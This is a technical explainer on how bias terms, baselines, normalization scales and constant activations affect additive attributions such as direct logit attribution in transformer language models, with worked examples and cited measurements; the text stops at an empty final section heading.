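# Bias Terms, Baselines and Normalization Constants in Additive Attributions of Neural Network Outputs

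## Additive attribution and the part it leaves over

A neural network is a function with many learned parameters. It takes numbers that encode a picture, a sentence or a row of a table and returns other numbers, such as a score for each possible answer. Attribution methods try to explain one such score by dividing it among the things that went into it. An additive attribution is a list of numbers that should add up to the score. In practice, they rarely add up to the whole score, and the remainder can be larger than any number on the list.

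Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the first general definition. They noticed that six existing methods all explained a prediction with a function of the same form:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + φ2·z2 + … + φM·zM

Each z equals 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φi is the contribution of feature i, and φ0 is what remains when every feature is absent. With all features present, the formula turns into an identity that applies to any additive attribution:

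output = sum of contributions + remainder term

Each contribution is assigned to a component, which can be a pixel, a word, a table column or a part of the network itself. The remainder term is the part of the output that is not assigned to any component. The contributions and the remainder add up to the output by construction, because any list of contributions has some remainder that makes the sum correct. This identity is therefore useful for bookkeeping, but it gives no evidence that the contributions are good ones.

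Completeness requires the contributions to sum exactly to a stated target. The target can be the output f(x), but more often it is the difference f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this difference the closest thing the field has to a universal target. An attribution can sum exactly to the difference and still leave the f(x′) part of f(x) unexplained.

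*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes input attribution, which divides the output among the elements of the input, from component attribution, which divides it among the internal parts of the network.

Three methods are commonly used to attribute an output to the inputs. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Integrated gradients averages that derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average the change in the output when each feature is added, over every possible order of adding the features. The main method for attributing an output to a model's internal parts is direct logit attribution,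 which measures how far the vector produced by each part of a language model points in the direction that raises a given word's score.

### A linear example

At the input (1, 2), the function f = 2·x1 + x2 + 3 outputs 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Here are three ways to account for that output.

| Accounting | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
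| Baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Baseline (0, 0), constant spread over the inputs | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 7 |

With the baseline at (0, 0), each input receives its weight times its value, and the constant 3 is left over. With the baseline at (1, 0), x1 equals its reference value, so it receives nothing. The remainder is 5, the function's value at that baseline. The last row starts with the attributions (2, 2) and divides the constant 3 in proportion to them, which adds 1.5 to each.

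Someone who saw only the bars would conclude from the first row that the two inputs matter equally, and from the second that x1 has no effect. In both rows the remainder is larger than either bar. The third row has no remainder only because a rule divides the constant between the inputs, and the function does not determine that rule. Giving the whole constant to x1 would produce shares of 5 and 2, which also sum to 7. The choice of attribution method does not explain the differences in the table, because on a linear function integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for any single baseline, and gradient times input agrees with both when the baseline is zero.

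The remainder is easy to get wrong, even in a case this simple. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method uses the expected output as its base value, φ0. If the average input is (1, 1), the expected output is 6, the shares are 0 and 1, and the total is 7, as it should be. But their paper's corollary for linear models sets φ0 equal to the bias, here 3, which gives a total of 4. The corollary gives the correct total only when the weights times the average inputs sum to zero.

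Even when the remainder is zero, the ranking of inputs can depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey's survey gives the example of f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients attributes one half to each input when the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to x1 and 1 to x2 when the baseline is (1, 0). The function equals zero at both baselines, so neither attribution leaves a remainder. The survey also cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice of baseline is probably one of several causes of this disagreement.

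### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which suit additive attribution because much of their computation is addition. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Every later layer computes a new vector and adds it to the sum so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

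Two kinds of layer add vectors to the stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions in the text, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. In the original design, these steps also add biases, which are learned constants that don't depend on the input. Ferrando and colleagues list Llama, PaLM and OLMo among the newer models that omit many of these biases.

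A final normalization follows the last layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The unembedding matrix then turns the normalized vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and some models add another bias here. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them to produce probabilities.

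If one ignores the biases and the normalization, the logit of a token splits cleanly:

logit = embedding·u + (head outputs)·u + (MLP outputs)·u

Here u is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, and the dot product measures how far a vector points along u. Ferrando and colleagues give the decomposition in this form. Elhage and colleagues also set biases and normalization aside, a simplification they considered mostly superficial. Biases can move into the weights if we add a dimension that always equals one. They noted that layer normalization merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This qualification is important because the scaling varies with the input, so no fixed rewriting of the weights can remove it.

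Researchers usually deal with this by freezing the scale. They run the model, record the number by which the final normalization divided, and treat it as a constant. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions not to use a word can backfire, divides the output of each attention and MLP layer by the recorded root mean square, applies the gain, and projects the result onto the target word's direction. These contributions and the embedding's add up to the logit.

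Additive attributions can account for nearly all of a model's output. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models with three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. The contributions of all heads and MLP layers summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's logit (a nat is the unit of natural-log probability). No single head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so an answer worth 1.3 nats needed at least seven heads. The 0.05-nat gap is small compared with the total, but less obviously small compared with the contribution of a single head.

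### Where the remainder comes from

The remainder has four sources, all of which can appear in one chart: learned constants, the output at a reference input, normalization factors that all components share, and approximation or reconstruction errors.

Learned constants, or biases, correspond to the 3 in the linear example. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, observe that a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, so D scores cannot summarize it. Leaving out the constant matters more in a deep network, where every neuron may have a bias and later layers transform each one, so the omissions compound. One of their small examples is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1, but the function is flat at that point, so gradient times input gives the only input a contribution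 of zero, and the entire output is attributed to a bias. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the input the full 1, because the function rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and x.

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, measured how large such constants get in BERT, an older language model. They ran 10,000 sentences through it and split each token's vector into four terms: the input embedding, the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the accumulated biases. They measured each term's share by its projection onto the whole vector, so that the shares sum to one. The bias term was the largest of the four at layer 11, and it made up as much as 23% of the output vector, against 4.5% for the input embedding, although they had expected it to be a meaningless side effect of the architecture. Their bias term also includes the means that LayerNorm subtracts,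 which depend on the input, so the figure somewhat overstates the learned constants. The bias share should be smaller in models with fewer biases.

Methods differ in how they treat these constants. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traces credit backward from a predicted token, drops the attention and MLP biases on the ground that a constant carries no information about the particular input. *DecompX* (2023) divides each bias among the input tokens, with weights based on the absolute dot product between the bias and each token's vector. Although a bias parameter is the same for every input, a bias in the residual stream passes through the final normalization, so what it adds to the logit changes from one input to the next. This weakens the argument for dropping it.

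Reference outputs arise whenever a method measures change from a baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline at which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. The shares then nearly sum to the output itself, so a reader can ignore the baseline when interpreting the total, but not when interpreting the individual shares, as the product example above shows. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a method that gives irrelevant inputs a share of zero needs a baseline. Without one, the shares for a constant function would all be zero, yet they would have to sum to the constant.

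Shared normalization factors are harder to see, because their effect does not appear in the sum when the scale is held fixed. The scale depends on the whole residual stream, so every component affects it and it cannot be assigned to any one of them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the measured contributions of heads involved in recalling facts varied somewhat between prompts for this reason. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured a related effect by deleting one sentence at a time from prompts. They split the resulting change in the answer's log-odds into a direct part, which keeps the original scale, and a part due to the change of scale. The rescaling part was between 6.0% and 16.2% of the size of the direct part, and had the opposite sign in about half of cases.

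Attributions can sum exactly to the output and still credit contributions that don't affect it. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) studies video classifiers whose final normalization cancels the length of the residual stream. Projecting each contribution onto the classifier's own weights reproduces the logit exactly, but it also credits a video token that only lengthens the stream, even though removing that token's effect would not change the logit. Correcting the classifier's weight direction for the normalization removed 32 to 44% of it.

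Chlenski and colleagues write a token's log-probability under the softmax as its logit minus a constant C, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. C is the same for every token in the vocabulary and belongs to no head or layer. Contributions that sum to the logit therefore differ from the log-probability by C. If the target is the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, C cancels.

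The last source is the error introduced when a method replaces the network's internal vectors with combinations of learned dictionary features, which are easier to interpret but never reproduce the vectors perfectly. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports this error separately. In one example, the model preferred one token over another by 4.31 logits, and direct logit attribution gave a total 0.04 higher. That gap is distinct from the reconstruction residual, which made up 0.09 of the attributed total and belonged to no feature.

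*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) bases two measures on this distinction. Additivity error compares the sum of the contributions with the output of the substitute model, which runs on reconstructed vectors. Attribution error compares the same sum with the output of the original network. If the network returns 7 for an input and the substitute returns 6.5, contributions that sum to 6.5 have no additivity error but fall 0.5 short of the original network's output.

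## Constant vectors in direct logit attribution

Part of what attention heads and MLP layers add to the residual stream is the same for every input. In direct logit attribution, an analyst can assign that constant part to the head that produced it, assign it to the layer, or list it separately. This choice can change which head appears to matter most.

Learned constants enter at five places:

| Constant | Where the model adds it | What lies between it and the logit |
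|---|---|---|
| Value bias, bV | to each token's value vector, inside a head | the head's output matrix, the final normalization and the unembedding |
| Attention output bias, bO | to the sum of a layer's heads | the final normalization and the unembedding |
| MLP output bias, bM | to the output of an MLP layer | the final normalization and the unembedding |
| Final shift, β | at the end of the final normalization | the unembedding |
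| Unembedding bias, bU | to the logits | nothing |

The table omits some biases because they do not add a fixed vector. Query and key biases can change how a head distributes its attention, and an MLP's input bias changes how strongly its neurons activate. These biases pass through a nonlinear function before they affect the residual stream, so their effect depends on the input. The shift in the LayerNorm before an attention layer does add a fixed vector. It passes through the head's linear value matrix, so it acts as part of the value bias.

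### Folding

A head multiplies the normalized vector xs of each token s by a value matrix WV and adds the value bias. It then averages the results, using its attention weights as, and multiplies the average by an output matrix WO:

head output = Σ as·(xs·WV + bV)·WO

= Σ as·xs·WV·WO + (Σ as)·bV·WO

The softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so the second term is bV·WO. The head adds this same vector however it distributes its attention across tokens.

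The network therefore computes the same function if one sets every value bias in a layer to zero and changes the layer's output bias to

new bO = bO + Σ bV·WO, summed over the heads.

This is folding, and it also works at the end of the network. Let n be the residual stream after the final normalization has subtracted the mean and divided by the scale, γ the learned gain, and u the token's column in the unembedding matrix. Then

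logit = (n ⊙ γ + β)·u + bU = n·(γ ⊙ u) + (β·u + bU)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gain moves into the unembedding matrix, and β becomes part of the unembedding bias. GPT-2 has no unembedding bias of its own, but it acquires one when β moves.

For a given output token, β·u + bU is the same on every input, whereas the contributions of the layer biases vary because the final normalization rescales them. Its value differs between tokens, so it usually affects the difference between two tokens' logits. Only the part shared by all tokens has no effect on the probabilities.

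The derivation fails if the attention weights do not sum to 1. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes such a case in GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI. Each head has a learned "sink logit" that takes some of the probability away from the real tokens, so the remaining weights sum to less than 1, by an amount that depends on the input. The contribution of a value bias in such a head would therefore vary with the input, and folding it into a fixed output bias would change what the network computes.

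### A two-head example

Suppose an attention layer has two heads, nothing else adds to the residual stream, and the normalization scale stays fixed. Head A contributes 0.6 to a token's logit from its input and 0.9 from its value bias. Head B contributes 1.0 from its input and −0.2 from its value bias. The layer's output bias contributes 0.1.

| | Unfolded | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.5 | 0.6 |
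| Head B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Bias row | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A's contribution is almost twice B's before folding but smaller than B's after it. Both columns describe the same network on the same input, and both sum to 2.4, so completeness is not a reason to prefer either.

Deleting the heads does not settle the question. Setting A's output to zero lowers the logit by 1.5 in the unfolded network but by only 0.6 in the folded one, where the layer bias still includes A's constant. No experiment on the network's inputs and outputs could settle it, because the function depends only on the total of the constants, 0.8. Every prediction would stay the same if A had all 0.8, or if A had 5 and the rest of the network had −4.2.

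The value biases and the output bias each enter the layer's output at every position with a weight of 1, so the gradient for a head's value bias is the gradient for the output bias multiplied by the head's output matrix. How the biases divide the total between them depends on their starting values and on the optimizer. The fact that the 0.9 comes from A's own parameters therefore doesn't show that training put it there for a reason. The folded column is the better default for anyone who wants to know how the heads responded to a particular input, because it leaves each head with only the part that can change with the input.

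### How TransformerLens reports the constants

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) contains the source code that a widely used open-source library runs for direct logit attribution. By default, the library folds the value biases, the gain and β when it loads a model. It then offers several ways to split the residual stream, which put the remaining layer biases in different places:

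| Function | Rows it returns | Where the layer biases go |
|---|---|---|
| `get_full_resid_decomposition`, with individual neurons | heads, neurons, embeddings, "bias" | all in the "bias" row |
| `get_full_resid_decomposition`, with whole MLP layers | heads, MLP layers, embeddings, "bias" | attention biases in the "bias" row, MLP biases inside the MLP rows |
| `decompose_resid` | attention layers, MLP layers, embeddings | inside each layer's row |
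| `stack_head_results` | heads | left out, unless the user asks for a "remainder" row |

The label "bias" therefore means different things depending on an option that seems to control only the level of detail. The "remainder" row is the residual stream minus the head outputs, so it contains the embeddings and MLP outputs as well as the biases. It varies with the input and can be large for reasons unrelated to constants.

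A layer's output includes its biases without labeling them separately. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* defines an attention layer's output as the sum of its heads' results plus bO. In the folded example above, the attention layer's row would be 2.4, while its two heads sum to 1.6. A reader who didn't know this convention might attribute the 0.8 difference to a missing head.

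A separate function, `logit_attrs`, turns these vectors into contributions to a logit. It subtracts each vector's mean if the model uses LayerNorm, divides by the recorded scale, and takes the dot product with the token's unembedding column. It does not add the unembedding bias bU, so even the full decomposition, with its "bias" row, sums to the logit minus bU. After folding, bU includes β·u. If the token in the example had a folded unembedding bias of 0.7, the rows would still sum to 2.4, but the model's logit would be 3.1.

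The same function can compare two tokens by projecting onto the difference between their unembedding columns. It again leaves out the constant, here the difference between the two tokens' unembedding biases, so a user has to add it by hand to check a sum against the model's output.

`logit_attrs` does not apply the gain γ, because folding normally multiplies γ into the unembedding matrix beforehand. If users switch off folding, the function projects every component onto the wrong direction, and adding a constant afterwards cannot correct the sum.

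### Measurements in BERT and GPT-2

The most detailed measurements of these constants come from older models. Mickus and colleagues found a large bias term in their four-term split of BERT. They included each head's value bias in that term, so the attention term contained only what depends on the input.

They also tested how much BERT's predictions depend on the bias term. The model had to recover words, most of them hidden in its input, from sums of some or all of the four terms. With all four terms, BERT's own output layer recovered 57.33% of the words, compared with 32.45% without the bias term. The feed-forward term alone gave 1.36%, and adding the bias term to it raised accuracy to 48.78%.

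The bias term alone gave only 4.44%, so it carries little information about which word is missing. Mickus and colleagues also trained a new output layer for each combination of terms, and average accuracy was nearly the same without the bias term (55.49%) as with it (55.69%). BERT's original output layer was trained on vectors that include the bias term, so it is less accurate without it. Dropping the constant from a chart therefore removes little information about the word but much of the explanation for the logit. The 25-point drop in accuracy is not due to learned constants alone, because the bias term also includes LayerNorm's means.

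Such figures may not hold for other models, even similar ones. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, applied the same kind of split to translation models, three of which differed only in their random seed. They correlated changes in the direction of the bias term during training with changes in translation quality. The strength of the correlation was 0.095 for one seed and 0.413 for another. Across their tests, seeds often differed as much as models with different training data did.

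The final shift β has a more specific role. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, removed it from BERT and GPT-2 and averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 text sequences. They then compared the average with the frequency of words in the training data. The table gives the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical:

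| Model | With β | Without β |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In GPT-2 small, the number that β adds to a word's logit has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. The constant raises the logits of common words and lowers those of rare ones before any head or MLP layer contributes. It also changes with the vocabulary of the training data. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts from machine-learning papers, its correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

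A constant's location in the architecture is a poor guide to what it does. BERT's unembedding bias has a separate number for every word, which makes it a likely place to store word frequency, but removing it from BERT base raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23.

In GPT-2 small, this means that part of the logit difference between a common word and a rare one comes from no component. If the analyst leaves out the constant, the contributions do not add up to the model's actual logit difference. The omission matters less in larger models. Removing β raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL matches word frequencies just as well as the small model, so most of that information must come from somewhere else. If it comes from heads and MLP layers, direct logit attribution will attribute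 to them an effect that comes from a constant in GPT-2 small.

The same constant affects the logit lens, a method that applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which words already score highly. *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)* splits the result into a part that depends on the input and the constant β·W, where W is the unembedding matrix. It argues for dropping the constant when the aim is to learn what an intermediate state represents. This seems right, since with β included even a state that contained no information would produce a list of common words. But the constant should be kept when the aim is to find what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing, because the model would still add the constant.

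TransformerLens treats both versions as valid. According to a warning in its code comments, skipping the unembedding bias removes β only if the model has been folded. Otherwise, the normalization step has already added β.

### Subtracting each component's average output

Folding can move only constants that exist as parameters, but the input-dependent part of a head's output may also have an average far from zero. Mean-centring removes this average. The analyst runs the model on a large sample of text, averages each component's output, subtracts that average from the component's output, and adds it to the constant row.

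Suppose that in the two-head example the input-dependent parts of A and B contribute 0.1 and 0.9 on average, and 0.6 and 1.0 on this input. Mean-centring reduces these contributions to 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and raises the constant row from 0.8 to 1.8. The total is still 2.4, but A again has the larger contribution. Head B's contribution was large before centring, but it is nearly the same on most inputs.

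Mean-centring has the advantage over folding that its result does not depend on which parameters hold the biases. In the unfolded network, A's average contribution would be 1.0 and B's 0.7, and subtracting these from 1.5 and 0.8 would again leave 0.5 and 0.1. However, the result depends on the sample of text used to compute the averages. If the analyst averages only over prompts for one task, and A contributes 0.6 on every prompt, A's share falls to zero even if A is the head that performs the task. Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, depends on the sample in the same way.

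The averages are large in practice. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) measured the average residual stream of Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. From layer 2 to layer 28, the average vector was 33% to 44% as long as a typical vector in the stream. Nearly every attention and MLP layer contributes a small vector to this average, and these vectors add up because they point partly in the same direction.

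The average is constant only within a certain kind of text. Tuomi compared the average direction for ordinary prose with those for other inputs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 to 0.98 for new prose, 0.76 to 0.84 for computer code, and close to 0 for a single repeated token. A chart centred on prose would therefore show some of the components' usual activity on code as unusual.

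Subtracting the average in an analysis doesn't change the model, but removing it from the running model seriously disrupts the model's predictions. When Tuomi removed the average direction at a single layer, the next-token distribution changed by a KL divergence of 0.27 to 1.43, depending on the layer. Removing an equally large amount along a random direction changed it by about 0.02.

Most of Phi-2's MLP neurons are inactive most of the time, mainly because of the average direction in their input. This direction typically affects a neuron 48 to 56 times as much as the neuron's own bias parameter does. The network has learned to use part of its residual stream as a bias. Mean-centred contributions are useful for identifying what is special about one input, but they leave out this average direction, on which the whole computation depends.

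### Constants in models without biases

Newer models have fewer learned biases, as the examples of Llama, PaLM and OLMo showed. Tuomi notes that PaLM's developers dropped them to make training more stable. To find out what replaces them, Tuomi calculated how much of the average direction at the MLP inputs comes from learned constants, meaning LayerNorm shifts and output biases. The ranges cover different layers:

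| Model | Share from learned constants |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 52 to 84% |
| Phi-2 | 41 to 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26 to 40% |
| GPT-2 medium | 10 to 32% |
| OPT-350m | −16 to −8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama, SmolLM2 | 0% |

The three models in the last row use RMSNorm and have no output biases or normalization shifts. They still have an average direction that keeps neurons inactive, which comes from what their layers compute. Qwen2.5's figure is probably not exactly zero, because that model has value biases, which Tuomi did not count. The negative figures for OPT-350m mean that its learned constants oppose the average that its layers compute, and at the MLP inputs the two nearly cancel. A chart for such a model could show two large constants whose combined effect is close to zero.

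Tuomi's models are small and include none of the leading open models of 2026, but the pattern still has a clear consequence for direct logit attribution. If a model has no biases, the analyst has nothing to fold and the chart looks cleaner because it has no bias row. However, the bars for the heads and MLP layers still include the constants, and only mean-centring would separate them.

Very large activations are another source of constants. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 numbers at a given layer are this large. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These activations always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

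Sun and colleagues tested whether these numbers act as biases by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and reduced its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing, with accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these numbers, but they don't have to vary with the input.

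These activations sit near the start of the text, while the model predicts the next token from the last position. Attention connects the two. Once the massive activations have appeared, most heads give most of their attention to the tokens that have them, which researchers call attention sinks. Sun and colleagues split the output of attention into a part from these tokens and a part from all others:

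attention output = Σ as·vs over sink tokens + Σ as·vs over other tokens

where vs is the value vector of token s. The first sum was nearly the same at every position in the text, and similar from one text to the next. Direct logit attribution credits it to the head like anything else the head adds. A head with a steady contribution on every prompt may therefore be doing little more than adding this vector.

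The vector resembles a value bias, but a head adds its value bias at full strength whatever it attends to, whereas it can add more or less of a sink token's value by changing its attention. This difference seems to matter, because GPT-2 has ordinary value and output biases and still develops massive activations. Missing biases therefore cannot be the only reason that massive activations form.

Sun and colleagues did prevent massive activations with a different kind of bias. They trained a GPT-2 model in which every head had one extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. A head could attend to this pair as much or as little as necessary. The model performed as well as the standard one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) takes this result as confirmation that attention sinks are an implicit bias. However, the experiment used only a small GPT-2 model.

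The evidence that massive activations work as biases is strong for LLaMA2 but weaker for language models in general. According to Tuomi, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that suppressing massive activations does not harm every model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment that weakened the training signal through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank but attention sinks remained, so a head can concentrate its attention on one token without massive activations.

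GPT-OSS would be a good test because its sink logits let a head attend to nothing but have no value vector, so they cannot supply a constant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* hypothesizes that these models still rely on massive activations at the first token to supply one. In any model, an analyst can check for such a constant by splitting each head's contribution by source token and giving the sink tokens a separate row. This requires no sample of other texts, unlike mean-centring, but it also removes any real information the head took from the sink tokens.

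## The final normalization layer

The two-head example kept the normalization scale fixed, although every head and MLP layer affects it. An analyst can treat the scale as a constant or try to account for each component's effect on it. On the same input, a component's contribution can be zero under one choice and large and negative under the other.

### The nonlinear step

Let r be the final residual stream, a vector with d entries. The two common normalization layers are

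LayerNorm(r) = ((r − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

RMSNorm(r) = (r / ρ) ⊙ γ

where μ is the mean of r's entries, σ is their standard deviation and ρ is their root mean square. Both denominators also contain a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, which the formulas below ignore.

Subtracting the mean is linear, because the mean of a sum of vectors is the sum of their means. Multiplying by the gain γ is also linear, and the shift β is one of the constants from the previous section. Only the division is nonlinear. Doubling r also doubles the denominator, so the output stays the same, whereas the output of a linear function would double.

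*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts LayerNorm with batch normalization, an older method common in image networks. Batch normalization uses a fixed scale after training, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, whereas LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a new scale for every token.

### The frozen-scale sum

Suppose the residual stream is the sum of n vectors c1, c2, …, cn, which are the embedding, the layer biases and the outputs of all heads and MLP layers. Let w = γ ⊙ u be the token's unembedding column multiplied by the gain. Then

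logit = w·r / ρ + k = Σ (w·ci / ρ) + k

where k is the constant β·u + bU from the previous section. The same formula works for LayerNorm if σ takes the place of ρ and one subtracts the mean of w's entries from w. The number w·ci / ρ, with ρ taken from the original run, is what direct logit attribution (DLA) assigns to component i.

This sum is exact apart from rounding. Gao and Gao's sums are off by about 0.05 nats, probably mostly because they ran the models in a 16-bit number format. They applied the formula to the margin between two labels, computing w from the difference between the labels' unembedding columns. In Qwen3-4B, the average margin was 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, attention in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11.

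Gao and Gao note that such agreement does not test whether the explanation is faithful. They used the contributions to predict that the margin would fall by 0.3 to 0.5 nats if they took seven heads with large direct contributions and replaced each head's output with its average. It fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. Replacing a head's output also changes what later layers compute, so the scale is only one possible reason for the shortfall.

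The formula leaves out the effect of each component on ρ. Written in terms of the components, the scale is

ρ² = (1/d) · Σi Σj ci·cj

Most of these terms involve two different components, and nothing in the network determines how to divide ci·cj between them. If one component c disappears from the stream, the squared length of the stream falls by

‖c‖² + 2c·(r − c)

Removing a component makes the scale smaller unless the component points strongly enough against the rest of the stream. A smaller scale makes every remaining contribution larger.

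### An example with two vectors

Suppose the stream has two entries and is the sum of two components, a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4). The readout direction w is (1, 0), and k is zero. For simplicity, the layer divides by the stream's Euclidean length, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor. The stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the logit is 3/5 = 0.6.

| Method | a | b | Sum |
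|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Removal, with the scale recomputed | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times vector | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

With a frozen scale, b's attribution is zero because b has no component along the readout direction. But removing b leaves the stream (3, 0), whose length is 3, and raises the logit from 0.6 to 1. The direct effect of b is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Removing a leaves (0, 4) and a logit of 0, so the direct effect of a is 0.6. The two direct effects add up to 0.2. They need not sum to the logit, because each measures a change from the full stream, and removing either vector also changes the scale they share.

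The gradient of the logit with respect to the stream is

(w − (w·r̂) r̂) / ‖r‖ = (0.64, −0.48) / 5 = (0.128, −0.096)

where r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) is the stream's direction. Its dot products with a and b are 0.384 and −0.384. These must cancel. Multiplying the whole stream by 1.01 leaves the logit unchanged, so the derivative along r is zero. The sum of gradient times vector over all components is exactly this derivative:

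∇·c1 + ∇·c2 + … + ∇·cn = ∇·r = 0

The same argument applies to any number of components and any direction w. Therefore, when the target is the final logit and the components are the vectors just before the normalization, gradient times vector leaves the whole logit in the remainder term.

A method can account for the scale and still satisfy completeness. The last row of the table averages the change in the logit when each vector is added first and when it is added second, with the logit of an empty stream set to 0. Vector a changes the logit by 1 when added first and by 0.6 when added second, an average of 0.8. Vector b changes it by 0 when added first and by −0.4 when added second, an average of −0.2. So completeness alone does not favour freezing the scale. However, the averages include streams that contain only one of the two vectors, and such streams may never occur when the network runs.

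### Splitting a removal into two parts

Chlenski and colleagues give a formula that connects the frozen-scale contribution with the effect of a removal. Let r′ be the stream after the change and ρ′ its scale. The change in the normalized stream is

r/ρ − r′/ρ′ = (r − r′)/ρ + r′·(ρ′ − ρ)/(ρρ′)

The first term keeps the original scale, and the second comes from the change of scale. If the change consists of removing one component c, projecting both terms onto w gives

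direct effect = w·c/ρ + (ρ′/ρ − 1) · logit′

where logit′ is the logit after the removal, without the constant k. The first term is the component's DLA. For b in the example, it is 0, and the rescaling term is (3/5 − 1) · 1 = −0.4. For a, the rescaling term is zero because the logit after the removal is zero.

The rescaling term depends on the logit that all the other components produce, so it can be large even when the component's own contribution is small. Suppose a head has a DLA of 0.10 for a logit of 15, and removing the head makes the scale 2% smaller. The rescaling term is then about −0.02 · 15 = −0.3, and the head's direct effect is about −0.2, so the head lowers the logit even though its DLA is positive. For a margin of 1 between two tokens, the same DLA and change in scale give a rescaling term of only about −0.02 and a direct effect of about 0.08. The rescaling term therefore tends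 to matter less for a narrow margin than for a single large logit.

Chlenski and colleagues found that the rescaling part was at most 16.2% as large as the part at the original scale, but one would expect it to be small in their setting. Their target was a margin, the log-odds of "true" against "false" on reading-comprehension questions. Deleting a sentence from the prompt can also move the scale in either direction, so the rescaling part added noise to the attributions with no consistent direction. It was also specific to the model, with an r² of 0.07 between the rescaling parts for one pair of models. These results support ignoring the scale when deleting sentences, but they do not measure the effect of removing a single head from the final stream.

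### How far DLA is from the direct effect

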